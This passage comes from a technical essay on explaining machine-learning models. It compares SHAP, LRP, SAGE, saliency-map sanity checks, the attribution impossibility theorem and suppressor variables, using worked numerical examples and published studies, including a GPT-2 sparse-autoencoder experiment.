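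In the tree that splits the nine cases on x1 first, for example, the outcomes have a variance of 10/9 before that split. Three cases go to a group with a variance of 2/9, so each gets a score of 8/9, the drop in variance. The other six go to a group with a variance of 11/9, so each gets −1/9. The nine scores add up to 2, the gain of that split.

A local score can be negative, although gain never is, when a split improves predictions for other cases but worsens the prediction for the case being explained. Sutera and colleagues also compared the local scores with TreeSHAP on images of handwritten digits. The absolute values had an average correlation close to 1, even though the local scores divide up impurity and TreeSHAP divides up a prediction.

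### From many local scores to one

To turn local scores into a global one, an analyst has to choose how to average them. In the example network, x1 has a SHAP value of 2/3 when it is −2 or 2, and −4/3 when it is 0. The absolute values average 8/9. For x2 the SHAP values are −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, and the average is 4/9. Other choices give other results:

| Score over the nine cases | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
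| Connection weight (no data) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average slope | 0 | 1/6 |
| Average absolute slope | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Average of gradient times input | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 8/9 | 4/9 |
| Average squared SHAP | 8/9 | 2/9 |

x1 is twice as important as x2 by mean absolute SHAP and four times as important by mean squared SHAP. The second ratio matches the inputs' shares of the variance. Someone who reports that an input has "67% of the importance" should therefore say which average they used.

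### Moving predictions and improving them

None of these scores depends on whether the predictions are right. SAGE scores each feature by how much it helps reduce the model's error. It defines v(S) as the reduction in average error when the model is given only the features in S, compared with always giving the average prediction, and then applies the Shapley formula. Covert and colleagues show that this equals computing SHAP values for the error on each case and averaging them with their signs kept.

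Suppose that the example network has learned the effect of x1 correctly but may have exaggerated the effect of x2. The table gives the SAGE values for squared error, with the average outcome held at 5/3:

| True effect of x2 | SAGE for x1 | SAGE for x2 | Mean absolute SHAP (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the network assumes | 8/9 | 2/9 | 8/9, 4/9 |
| Half as large | 8/9 | 0 | 8/9, 4/9 |
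| None | 8/9 | −2/9 | 8/9, 4/9 |

In the middle row, x2 has a real effect and the network uses it, but SAGE is zero because the network overestimates that effect by as much as it would underestimate it without x2. In the last row, using x2 only adds error. Mean absolute SHAP is the same in all rows because the network is the same. A lender who wants to simplify a model would use SAGE.

Scores based on error are also useful for monitoring. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, took a model that predicts how long hospital procedures last and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the SHAP values of the error for one of the rooms changed clearly at that point.

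Covert and colleagues tested whether the sum of a feature set's SAGE values tracks how well a model performs with those features. They retrained a model on each of thousands of random feature sets and compared its performance with the set's total. The two correlated well on all five datasets, but the correlations were within about 0.003 of those for permutation importance, a much simpler method. SAGE had a clearer advantage in computation over calculating SHAP values of the error case by case and averaging them, which needed 100 to 10,000 times as many runs of the model.

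### What an average hides

Taking absolute values removes the sign, so mean absolute SHAP shows that x1 matters in the example network but not that the output rises as x1 moves away from zero in either direction. The φ-table adds a direction by using a linear regression fitted to the model's own predictions on the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP. It lists each coefficient and its uncertainty next to the feature's SHAP score, and reports how much of the variation in the predictions the regression captures.

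For the example network, the φ-table would give x1 a SHAP score of 8/9 and a coefficient of 0, and x2 a SHAP score of 4/9 and a standardised coefficient of 0.39. Like connection weights, the coefficients miss the effect of x1, but its SHAP score shows that it matters. The regression captures only 15% of the variance, so straight lines describe this model badly.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a random forest that predicts house prices in California. The average number of people per household ranked second by SHAP, but its coefficient was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.07. Someone who saw only the ranking might have assumed that crowded districts get lower predictions. The intervals should be read cautiously because they don't account for using SHAP to choose the features.

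Averages also combine the size of a feature's effect with the number of cases it affects, as with bankruptcy. Lundberg and colleagues recommend plotting one dot per person for each feature. In their model of mortality among 14,407 people, these plots showed that some medical measurements with low average importance greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people.

When a model relies on different features for two groups of cases, an average over both may describe neither group. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) built a dataset in which only feature A predicts the class for half of the cases and only feature B for the other half. A single average would give each feature a weight of about 0.5. Their method, GAM, ranks the features for each case, groups cases with similar rankings and reports the most central case of each group. It found one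 group of 953 cases with a weight of 0.93 on A and another of 1,047 with a weight of 0.95 on B. However, GAM also drops the signs of the attributions, and the analyst chooses the number of groups. On data about poisonous mushrooms, its three groups had nearly the same top features.

### Interactions and functional decomposition

A third loss concerns features that work together. Compare model A, the illness model that responds only to fever and cough together, with a model in which each symptom adds 40 points:

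| | Neither | Fever only | Cough only | Both | Mean absolute SHAP (fever, cough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20, 20 |
| Additive model | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 20, 20 |

If the four combinations are equally common, the two models have identical global scores, even though a fever on its own changes nothing in model A and adds 40 points in the other.

Functional decomposition separates the two. It writes a model as a constant, plus an effect for each feature, plus a joint effect for each pair, and so on for larger sets. Each effect averages to zero over any of its features. Model A becomes

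prediction = 20 ± 20 (fever) ± 20 (cough) ± 20 (joint)

The sign for each symptom is plus if the patient has it. The joint sign is plus if the patient has both symptoms or neither. For the additive model, the constant is 40 and the joint effect is zero.

SHAP gives each feature its own effect and an equal share of every joint effect. For a patient with both symptoms in model A, fever gets 20 points for its own effect and 10 for its share of the joint effect, which makes 30, as before. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues provide for tree models, list each feature's own effect and each pair's joint effect separately. In their mortality model, these values showed that the difference in risk between men and women was greatest at age 60, which the ordinary SHAP values for sex didn't clearly show.

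A full decomposition of a model with 20 features has more than a million terms, so analysts usually stop at the 190 pairs. When the features are correlated, analysts must also choose how to divide the shared part, and different choices give different effects.

Regional explanations avoid the long list of terms by dividing the cases into regions. The GADGET algorithm, from *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), chooses splits that make a feature's local effects as similar as possible within each region. In model A, it could split on cough. Fever would then have no effect in one region and add 80 points in the other, so a single number would describe its effect accurately in each. *GRANITE* (2026) treats GADGET and several related methods as searches for regions where different explanations agree because the interactions there are small.

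GADGET would not split the example network's feature space, since the effect of x1 doesn't depend on x2. That effect reverses at zero, so the analyst would still need to plot it.

### A zero on every case

It would seem safe to discard a feature whose SHAP value is zero in every case in the data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that it isn't. A small version of their counterexample uses this model:

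| | x1 = −2 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = −2 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| x2 = 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 = 2 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Suppose only four cases of (x1, x2) occur, equally often: (−2, 0), (2, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 2). The output is then always half of x1, so x2 isn't needed to predict it, but marginal SHAP gives x1 zero every time and assigns the whole output to x2.

At (2, 0), for example, the average prediction is 0. Revealing x1 = 2 first lowers the expected prediction to −1, because half of the background cases have x2 at −2 or 2, where the model returns −3. Revealing x1 second raises the prediction from 0 to 1, which cancels the first change. The combinations that produce −3 never occur, so they affect the explanation but no real prediction.

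Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. The shuffled data include corners such as (2, 2), where x1 has a SHAP value of −2, and x1's mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 1/2. They prove that a feature with a small score on shuffled data has little effect on the predictions and is safe to drop. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, regardless of how accurately it approximates the exact values.

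### The trade-off

Shuffling still covers only values that appear in the data. Suppose the lender's formula adds 500 points for a promotional code that no past applicant has used. Every SHAP value for the code is zero, and shuffling a column of identical entries changes nothing, but the coefficient shows the 500 points. In a neural network, an input whose outgoing weights are all zero can't affect any prediction, even for cases nobody has tested. A connection weight of zero doesn't guarantee this, as x1 shows.

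Reading parameters also takes almost no computation, while local scores require running the model, often many times. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that methods that work for any model would need almost 2 days of processor time to explain their kidney disease dataset, and more than 3 years to include interactions, but TreeSHAP made both practical.

Unlike a coefficient or connection weight, local scores show which applicants a feature helped, which it hurt and by how much. They describe the model on the cases someone chose, so a different set of applicants can change both the individual scores and their average. Coefficients and connection weights don't depend on that choice, but they don't show which parts of the model are ever used for real applicants.

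## Do the scores describe what the model computes?

Anyone can check a score for the six-weight network against its formula. For a network with millions of parameters, nobody knows the right scores in advance, so researchers rely on indirect tests. They replace inputs, retrain the model, simulate data with known answers, scramble the parameters or change the model's internal signals. A method can do well on one test and badly on another because the tests don't all measure the same thing.

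### Removing inputs

The most common test is deletion, which Achtibat and colleagues used on language models. The analyst replaces the top-ranked inputs, and the faster the prediction falls, the better the ranking.

The result depends on what replaces the inputs. At (0, 2), the example network outputs 1, and LRP and SHAP divide the credit differently:

| Case (0, 2) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 1 |
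| SHAP | −4/3 | 2/3 |
| Fall in output when 0 replaces the input | 0 | 1 |
| Average fall when a random value from the data replaces it | −4/3 | 2/3 |

Each method gets a perfect result when the test makes the same comparison as the method. A benchmark that sets deleted inputs to zero therefore favours methods that compare with zero.

Like marginal SHAP, deletion can produce impossible inputs. The prediction may fall because the input is strange rather than because the model needed what was deleted. Some researchers replace parts of an image with a blurred copy, which keeps the colours but removes the detail. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

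The 2019 paper *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* introduced infidelity, which also takes the size of the scores into account. A simple version adds up the scores of the changed inputs to predict how much the output will fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction over many changes. At (2, 2), LRP gives the inputs 2 and 1, and SHAP gives them 2/3 each. Which method has the lower infidelity again depends on the replacement value. Setting x1, x2 or both to 0 lowers the output by 2, 1 and 3 respectively, so LRP has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 14/9. Setting them to −2 lowers the output by 0, 1 and 1, so LRP has an infidelity of 8/3 and SHAP has 2/9.

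### Retraining after the removal

ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The analyst removes the top-ranked inputs from every training case, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls.

But the retrained model is a different model, as in an ablation study. In the homeowner example, a faithful score gives all the credit to home ownership. When that input is removed, the retrained model uses property tax instead and loses no accuracy, so ROAR would count the faithful score as a failure. In images, the shape of the removed region can also reveal the answer, since a bird-shaped gap still suggests a bird. ROAR is better suited to finding inputs that carry information no other input has.

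### Known answers

With simulated data, the researcher knows which inputs determine the outcome. Koenen and Wright trained a relu network on 2,000 cases generated by

outcome = X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 + noise

The input X2 has an average of 2 and a gradient close to 1 in every case. Gradient times input averages about 2, and methods that compare each case with the average give values that average about 0. All three results describe the network correctly, so knowing the formula doesn't settle which score is right. Koenen and Wright point out that one earlier benchmark used gradients as the correct answer and another used Shapley values. Each choice favours methods that compute something similar.

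We also can't infer what a network computes from the formula that generated its data, because the network may have learned something else that predicts equally well. This may have happened with Kingston's simulated series. The Olden simulation, in which connection weights performed best, has the same limitation.

For photographs, the known answer is usually an outline of the object, and a map passes the test if its highest scores fall inside the outline. This assumes that the model bases its prediction on the object. A faithful map of the lipstick detector that relied on people's eyes would fail the test, while a map that wrongly highlighted the lips would pass.

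### Scrambling the parameters

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct attributions. A saliency map is an image that shows each pixel's attribution. Replacing a network's trained parameters with random numbers destroys what it learned, so a map that describes what the network computes should change. They randomised the layers one by one, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original.

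In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels doesn't reflect any relationship between the images and their labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This popular method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit during the backward pass. Its maps barely changed even when every layer was randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a model.

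When the comparison ignored signs, the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still resembled the originals after several layers had been randomised, and the outline of a bird remained visible. The correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began if signs were included. The image probably remained visible because both methods multiply by the pixel's value.

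Scores computed from a model's parameters can still fail the randomisation test. A linear model's coefficients pass, but Garson's algorithm in Goh's form fails. The outgoing weights cancel out of it, so randomising all of them changes no scores.

### Why some LRP rules ignore the last layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same failure in several versions of LRP and explained it mathematically. Under the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, each unit divides its relevance into positive shares. Over many layers, this mixes the relevance until the result no longer depends on where it started.

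A small example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that each layer has two units. Each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the left-hand output, say "cat", the left-hand unit one layer down gets 60%. If it starts at "dog", that unit gets 40%. Every further layer divides the difference by five:

| Layers passed | Left-hand share, starting from "cat" | Left-hand share, starting from "dog" |
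|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 52% | 48% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 50.016% | 49.984% |

Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map. The last layers can then change only the map's overall scale, even though they determine the predicted class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

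Negative shares can prevent this, but the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 still converged in the experiments. LRP's basic rule does not converge in this way, because in relu networks it equals gradient times input. DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP builds on, also does not, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

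### The defence of LRP

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues defended the methods that had failed the randomisation tests. (Binder and some of the others had invented LRP.) They observed that guided backpropagation and several LRP rules do much better than gradient-based methods on deletion tests but worse under randomisation. They gave two reasons for distrusting the randomisation results.

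One problem is that random noise gets the best score, because the usual measure of similarity between maps, the structural similarity index, is lowest when two maps are unrelated. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which gives gradient-based methods an unearned advantage.

The other is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit receives two groups of signals through random weights, with the same number of signals in each group but one group ten times as strong. When the strong group raises the unit's sum, the weak group raises it by more than the strong group does only about 3% of the time.

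Randomising one layer of a ResNet may leave most of its output intact, because skip connections carry signals around each block of layers. Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer of such a network and found that its output scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. A faithful attribution map of the randomised network should therefore look similar to the original map.

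They conclude that randomisation should be used only as a yes/no check of whether the parameters affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also accept that deletion tests are imperfect, because the altered images are partly implausible and different alterations give different results.

These arguments are convincing about rankings, but they don't address the finding that the maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same. That comparison involved no randomisation, and a trained network treats the two classes differently. Good results on deletion tests don't address the finding either. A map that highlights a photograph's main objects, whatever the class, will do well on these tests because removing those objects usually lowers the prediction. Using the epsilon rule in the upper layers, as Samek and colleagues recommend, keeps negative relevance there and should help, but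 anyone who uses LRP to explain one class rather than another should compare the maps for both.

### Revised tests

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the result of a sanity check also depends on the task. They built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label in each task, so a good map should highlight a different object when the task changes. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on these images, so the result is no reason to prefer one to the other.

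*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revises the original model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). The new version, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of the image, which removes much of the noise. It also randomises from the bottom layer upwards, so that no trained lower layers remain. The largest difference in similarity between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, which suggests that noise did not cause most of the difference.

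Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures whether the map becomes more complex, instead of comparing the maps directly. Hedström and colleagues define complexity by how evenly a map's values spread over a histogram. This test needs less computation and doesn't reward noise in the original map, but it assumes that a random network should produce a more complex map than a trained one.

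Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses the original test, with mixed results:

- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a variant of LRP whose maps hardly change when the last three feed-forward layers become random. Their rank correlation with the originals is about 1.00.
- *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.963 after full randomisation, which looks like a clear failure. But the overlap between the top 10% of image patches is 0.109, close to the 0.10 that chance would produce, which looks like a pass.
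- *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains why LRP's positive-only rule and similar methods do well on deletion but barely respond to randomisation. It traces both results to how these methods align their maps with the input.

The number of benchmarks has also grown, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists at least 34 metrics. One does the opposite of a randomisation test. It changes the model without changing its behaviour, so any change in the scores is a fault. For example, the lender could record income as the difference from $60,000 and raise the formula's constant from 400 to 520. Every applicant's score stays the same. Our applicant's SHAP value for income stays at −30, but the coefficient times the value changes from +90 to −30.

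Better models don't reliably produce better maps either. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared explanation methods on image models of different sizes and found that the larger models' maps didn't consistently match the objects' outlines more closely.

### When methods disagree

Popular attribution methods often pick different features as the most important for the same prediction, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. Koenen and Wright found the same on the COMPAS data. But when they compared the scores for one feature at a time across all defendants, most of the methods that don't report plain gradients correlated strongly with one another.

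The lender's formula shows how both can be true. Consider a new applicant with an income of $60,000 and 15 years of credit history:

| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient times value | 120 | 90 |
| SHAP | 0 | 18 |

One method ranks income first and the other ranks credit history first because they use different baselines. Neither ranking is wrong. For every applicant, the two methods' values for income differ by exactly 120 points and their values for credit history by exactly 72, so for each feature the two sets of values are perfectly correlated across applicants. Koenen and Wright argue that different baselines cause much of the reported disagreement between methods.

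Whether a method agrees with others therefore doesn't prove it right or wrong. Methods that share a baseline, for example, can agree and still miss what an analyst wants to know.

### Intervening inside GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared weights and SHAP values with the effects of direct intervention. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that converts the language model's internal signals into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature represents a recognisable concept.

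The experiment had four steps:

1. Run film reviews through GPT-2 and record the 32,768 internal features at the last token of each review.
2. Train a probe, a small separate model, to predict from these features whether the review is positive. A linear probe was right 76% of the time.
3. Score each feature by its weight in the probe and by its SHAP value, averaged over 2,000 reviews with the signs kept.
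4. Increase one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measure how far the model shifts from "awful" towards "wonderful" as the next word.

Xie and Al-Moubayed did this for the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of reviews. They also trained a probe with one hidden layer on those features. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests:

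| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Linear | Averaged SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Hidden layer | Length of the outgoing weights | −0.011 | no sign |
| Hidden layer | Averaged SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Hidden layer | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Hidden layer | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

For the linear probe, the weights predicted whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful" but not how strongly, while SHAP predicted the strength but not the direction. For the hidden-layer probe, the three local methods agreed with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than any of them agreed with the measured effects.

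SHAP probably failed to recover the direction of the effects because its signed values were averaged. In a linear model, a feature's signed SHAP values average to its weight times the difference between its mean in the 2,000 reviews and its mean in the 100 background reviews. Both sets came from the same collection, so this difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly chance. The lender would have the same problem, since the applicants' gains and losses from income cancel out. The size of the difference is less arbitrary because features that vary more tend to have larger differences, which may be why averaged SHAP still tracked the size of the effects.

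SHAP values for single reviews avoid the averaging. For each of 100 reviews, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off the features that ranked highest by either the local or the averaged values, and computed the correlations within that review. For the linear probe, the averages were:

| Features compared | Effect | Local SHAP | Averaged SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Size | 0.414 | −0.269 |
| All | Direction | 0.135 | −0.158 |
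| Active in the review | Size | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Active in the review | Direction | 0.144 | −0.311 |

Local SHAP predicted the size of the effect much better than averaged SHAP only when inactive features were included. Switching off a feature that is already zero has no effect, and local SHAP scores reflect which features are active in the review. Among active features alone, local SHAP had no advantage, and with the hidden-layer probe averaged SHAP was clearly better, at 0.371 against 0.077.

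Local SHAP still scored higher than averaged SHAP on direction with both probes, but its correlation was only about 0.1, and much of its lead came from averaged SHAP being worse than chance. All 100 reviews shared one set of averaged values, so another background sample might have changed the size of the lead.

In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited reviews so that they knew what had changed. They either deleted the only emotional word in a sentence or added a clause such as "it was wonderful". They then checked how often a score ranked a feature that the edit had changed above one that it hadn't. Chance is 50%:

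| | Added clause | Deleted word |
|---|---|---|
| Local SHAP | 79% | 52% |
| Averaged SHAP | 79% | 51% |
| Probe weights | 61% | 50% |

GPT-2 itself responded in the expected direction to 77% of the deletions, so the information was present in the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, which makes each change hard to detect. An auditor who relied on these scores would be more likely to notice the effect of something present than of something absent.

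The main limitation is that the scores explain the probe, while the effects are measured in GPT-2. A probe can rely on a feature that is common in positive reviews even if GPT-2 never uses it to predict the next word. The low correlations therefore show that explaining a probe is a poor way to find out which features GPT-2 uses. They aren't evidence that SHAP misdescribes the probe, because SHAP values for a linear probe are exact.

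The evidence is also thin, coming from one layer of one small model and one task. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the first comparison on ten random sets of 20 features, no single result was significant after correction. For the linear probe, however, the average correlations were similar, at 0.264 for SHAP and size and 0.320 for weights and direction.

### What no share can reveal

The example from Kumar and colleagues showed that a positive share doesn't mean a higher value would help. A negative share doesn't show whether a higher value would help either. Two models that use only income could both give an applicant 550 points and have an average of 580, so income's share would be −30 points in both. Yet one model might give a higher score to people with slightly more income than hers, and the other might give them a lower score.

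Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness, another name for efficiency: the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model.

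SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns how the prediction changes when one feature moves within a chosen distance of its current value. It assumes that some of the background data lie outside this range, and that the model could behave in any of the ways under consideration inside the range while being piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

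Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the attributions can reliably tell apart any two behaviours, such as rising and falling with income. The rule's accuracy on the rising model it handles worst and its accuracy on the falling model it handles worst add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the applicant, then adjusts their behaviour far away so that both have the same attribution.

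SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from their attributions. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, since the attributions then reveal the coefficients. It also doesn't cover the gradient, which gives the correct answer for small enough changes. In ReLU networks, dividing the relevance from LRP's basic rule by a nonzero input recovers that gradient. The theorem also doesn't rule out using SHAP to explain why a prediction differs from the average.

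The theorem also describes the worst case, which trained networks might not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

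*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes a separate limit of per-feature scores, which affects even very simple functions. When a prediction depends on a group of correlated features together, these scores can't represent the model correctly, but a score for the whole group can.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about nearby changes by running the model on the changed inputs. To tell an applicant whether earning $5,000 more would raise her score, the lender can run the model again with the higher income. A thorough search needs more runs. Suppose a model has ten features and its output changes no faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs are then enough to test whether changing the features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such a change more than 90% of the time and raises no false alarms.

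## Does an input that matters to the model also matter in the world?

Running the lender's model again with a higher income shows how the applicant's score would change, but not whether she would become more likely to repay. Many people still read importance scores as evidence about the world. A neuroscientist who trains a model to detect a disease from brain scans may assume that the disease affects the regions with the largest weights. That assumption can be wrong even if the weights describe the model perfectly.

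### Suppressors

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors. The first records the brain signal of interest, z, mixed with the person's heartbeat, d. The second records only the heartbeat:

x1 = z + d

x2 = d

The heartbeat is independent of the brain signal, so x2 alone is useless for predicting z. But x1 − x2 equals z exactly, so the best model gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of −1. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor because the model uses it to cancel noise in another input.

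Suppose that z and d are each 1 or −1 with equal probability:

| z (also the prediction) | d | x1 | x2 | Marginal SHAP (x1, x2) | Conditional SHAP (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, −1 | −1/2, −1/2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

LRP's basic rule gives the same values as marginal SHAP here, because both inputs average zero. In the second row, both methods attribute a prediction about the brain entirely to the heartbeat sensor. Over the four cases, the mean absolute marginal SHAP value is 1 for both inputs. Permutation importance is also positive for x2, because shuffling it raises the average squared error from 0 to 2.

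A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, x1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class to be predicted, while x2 has a chance correlation of only 0.04. The best linear model still gives x2 twice the weight of x1, and the model's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that sex has a high importance score may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

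An auditor could make a similar mistake. Haufe and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may give weight to a protected attribute to remove its influence from the output. In the sensor example, the prediction is independent of the heartbeat only because the model uses x2, so deleting x2 would make the prediction depend on the heartbeat.

### Haufe's correction

Haufe and colleagues correct for suppressors by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each input varies and how much each pair varies together. If z and d have a variance of 1, x1 has a variance of 2, x2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The corrected values are:

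x1: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

x2: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

Each corrected value is the covariance of an input with the model's output. (If the model has several outputs, the correction also has to account for correlations between them.) The value shows how strongly the signal that the model extracts is present in that input, while the weights show how to extract it. A surgeon who has to avoid damaging a brain function needs the corrected values, because they show where the signal is, but an engineer building a device that a paralysed patient controls with brain activity needs the weights.

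The corrected values can reveal little about the model. For a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, the corrected values equal the covariance of each input with the outcome, which the analyst could have computed without a model. For other models, they depend on how good the model is, because if it extracts the wrong signal, the corrected values show which inputs contain that signal. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method that extends the correction to single predictions of nonlinear models.

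### Tests on data with suppressors

Wilming and colleagues tested how well common methods separate signal from suppressors. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that distinguished the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, and noise covered the whole image. A good classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left.

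They trained linear classifiers and compared each method's scores with the true location of the signal. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel with signal gets a higher score than one without, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right, and Haufe's correction had an AUROC close to 1. LIME and permutation importance stayed around 0.6, while SHAP and LRP did moderately well. LRP and permutation importance gave the corner with only the distractor much more importance than the corner with only the signal.

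The test measures whether a score describes the data correctly, so these results don't show that the methods misdescribed the classifiers. The classifiers' weights also highlighted the upper right corner, and a linear classifier's weights describe it completely.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a problem with two inputs. Both versions of SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance credit the suppressor. The deletion test does too, so a benchmark based on deletion gives higher scores to methods that credit suppressors. Haufe's correction gives the suppressor exactly zero credit, as do a few other methods that use the correlations in the data. Conditional SHAP also uses those correlations but still credits the suppressor.

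In *XAI-TRIS*, a later benchmark that covers nonlinear problems, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in images of 64 by 64 pixels and applied sixteen attribution methods to three types of model. In some versions, neighbouring background pixels were correlated, so the background could act as a suppressor. Popular methods were often no better at finding the blocks than random maps or edge detectors.

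### A watermark that every map highlights

In 2019, researchers reported using LRP to discover that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested in *Feature salience* whether maps like LRP's attribution maps show what a model has learned. They trained models on three sets of photographs to tell cats from dogs. In the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each had one, and in the third, none did.

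The watermark was a useful clue only in the first set, and the models trained on that set relied on it. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on similar images, but fell to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on both animals. Yet all five attribution methods, including versions of SHAP and LRP, highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of model. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while how the model was trained explained at most 3%.

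Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to conspicuous structures in the image. The methods also gave watermarks much less importance when low numbers represented bright pixels. LRP's results similarly depend on how the lender codes home ownership.

Some of these maps may still have been accurate about the model. When half of the test images had a watermark, the AUROC of the models trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87, so the watermark did affect their predictions. But a map that highlights a watermark is weak evidence that the model learned to use it as a clue. Comparing accuracy on images with different patterns of watermarks was a much better test.

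### What should count as a correct score?

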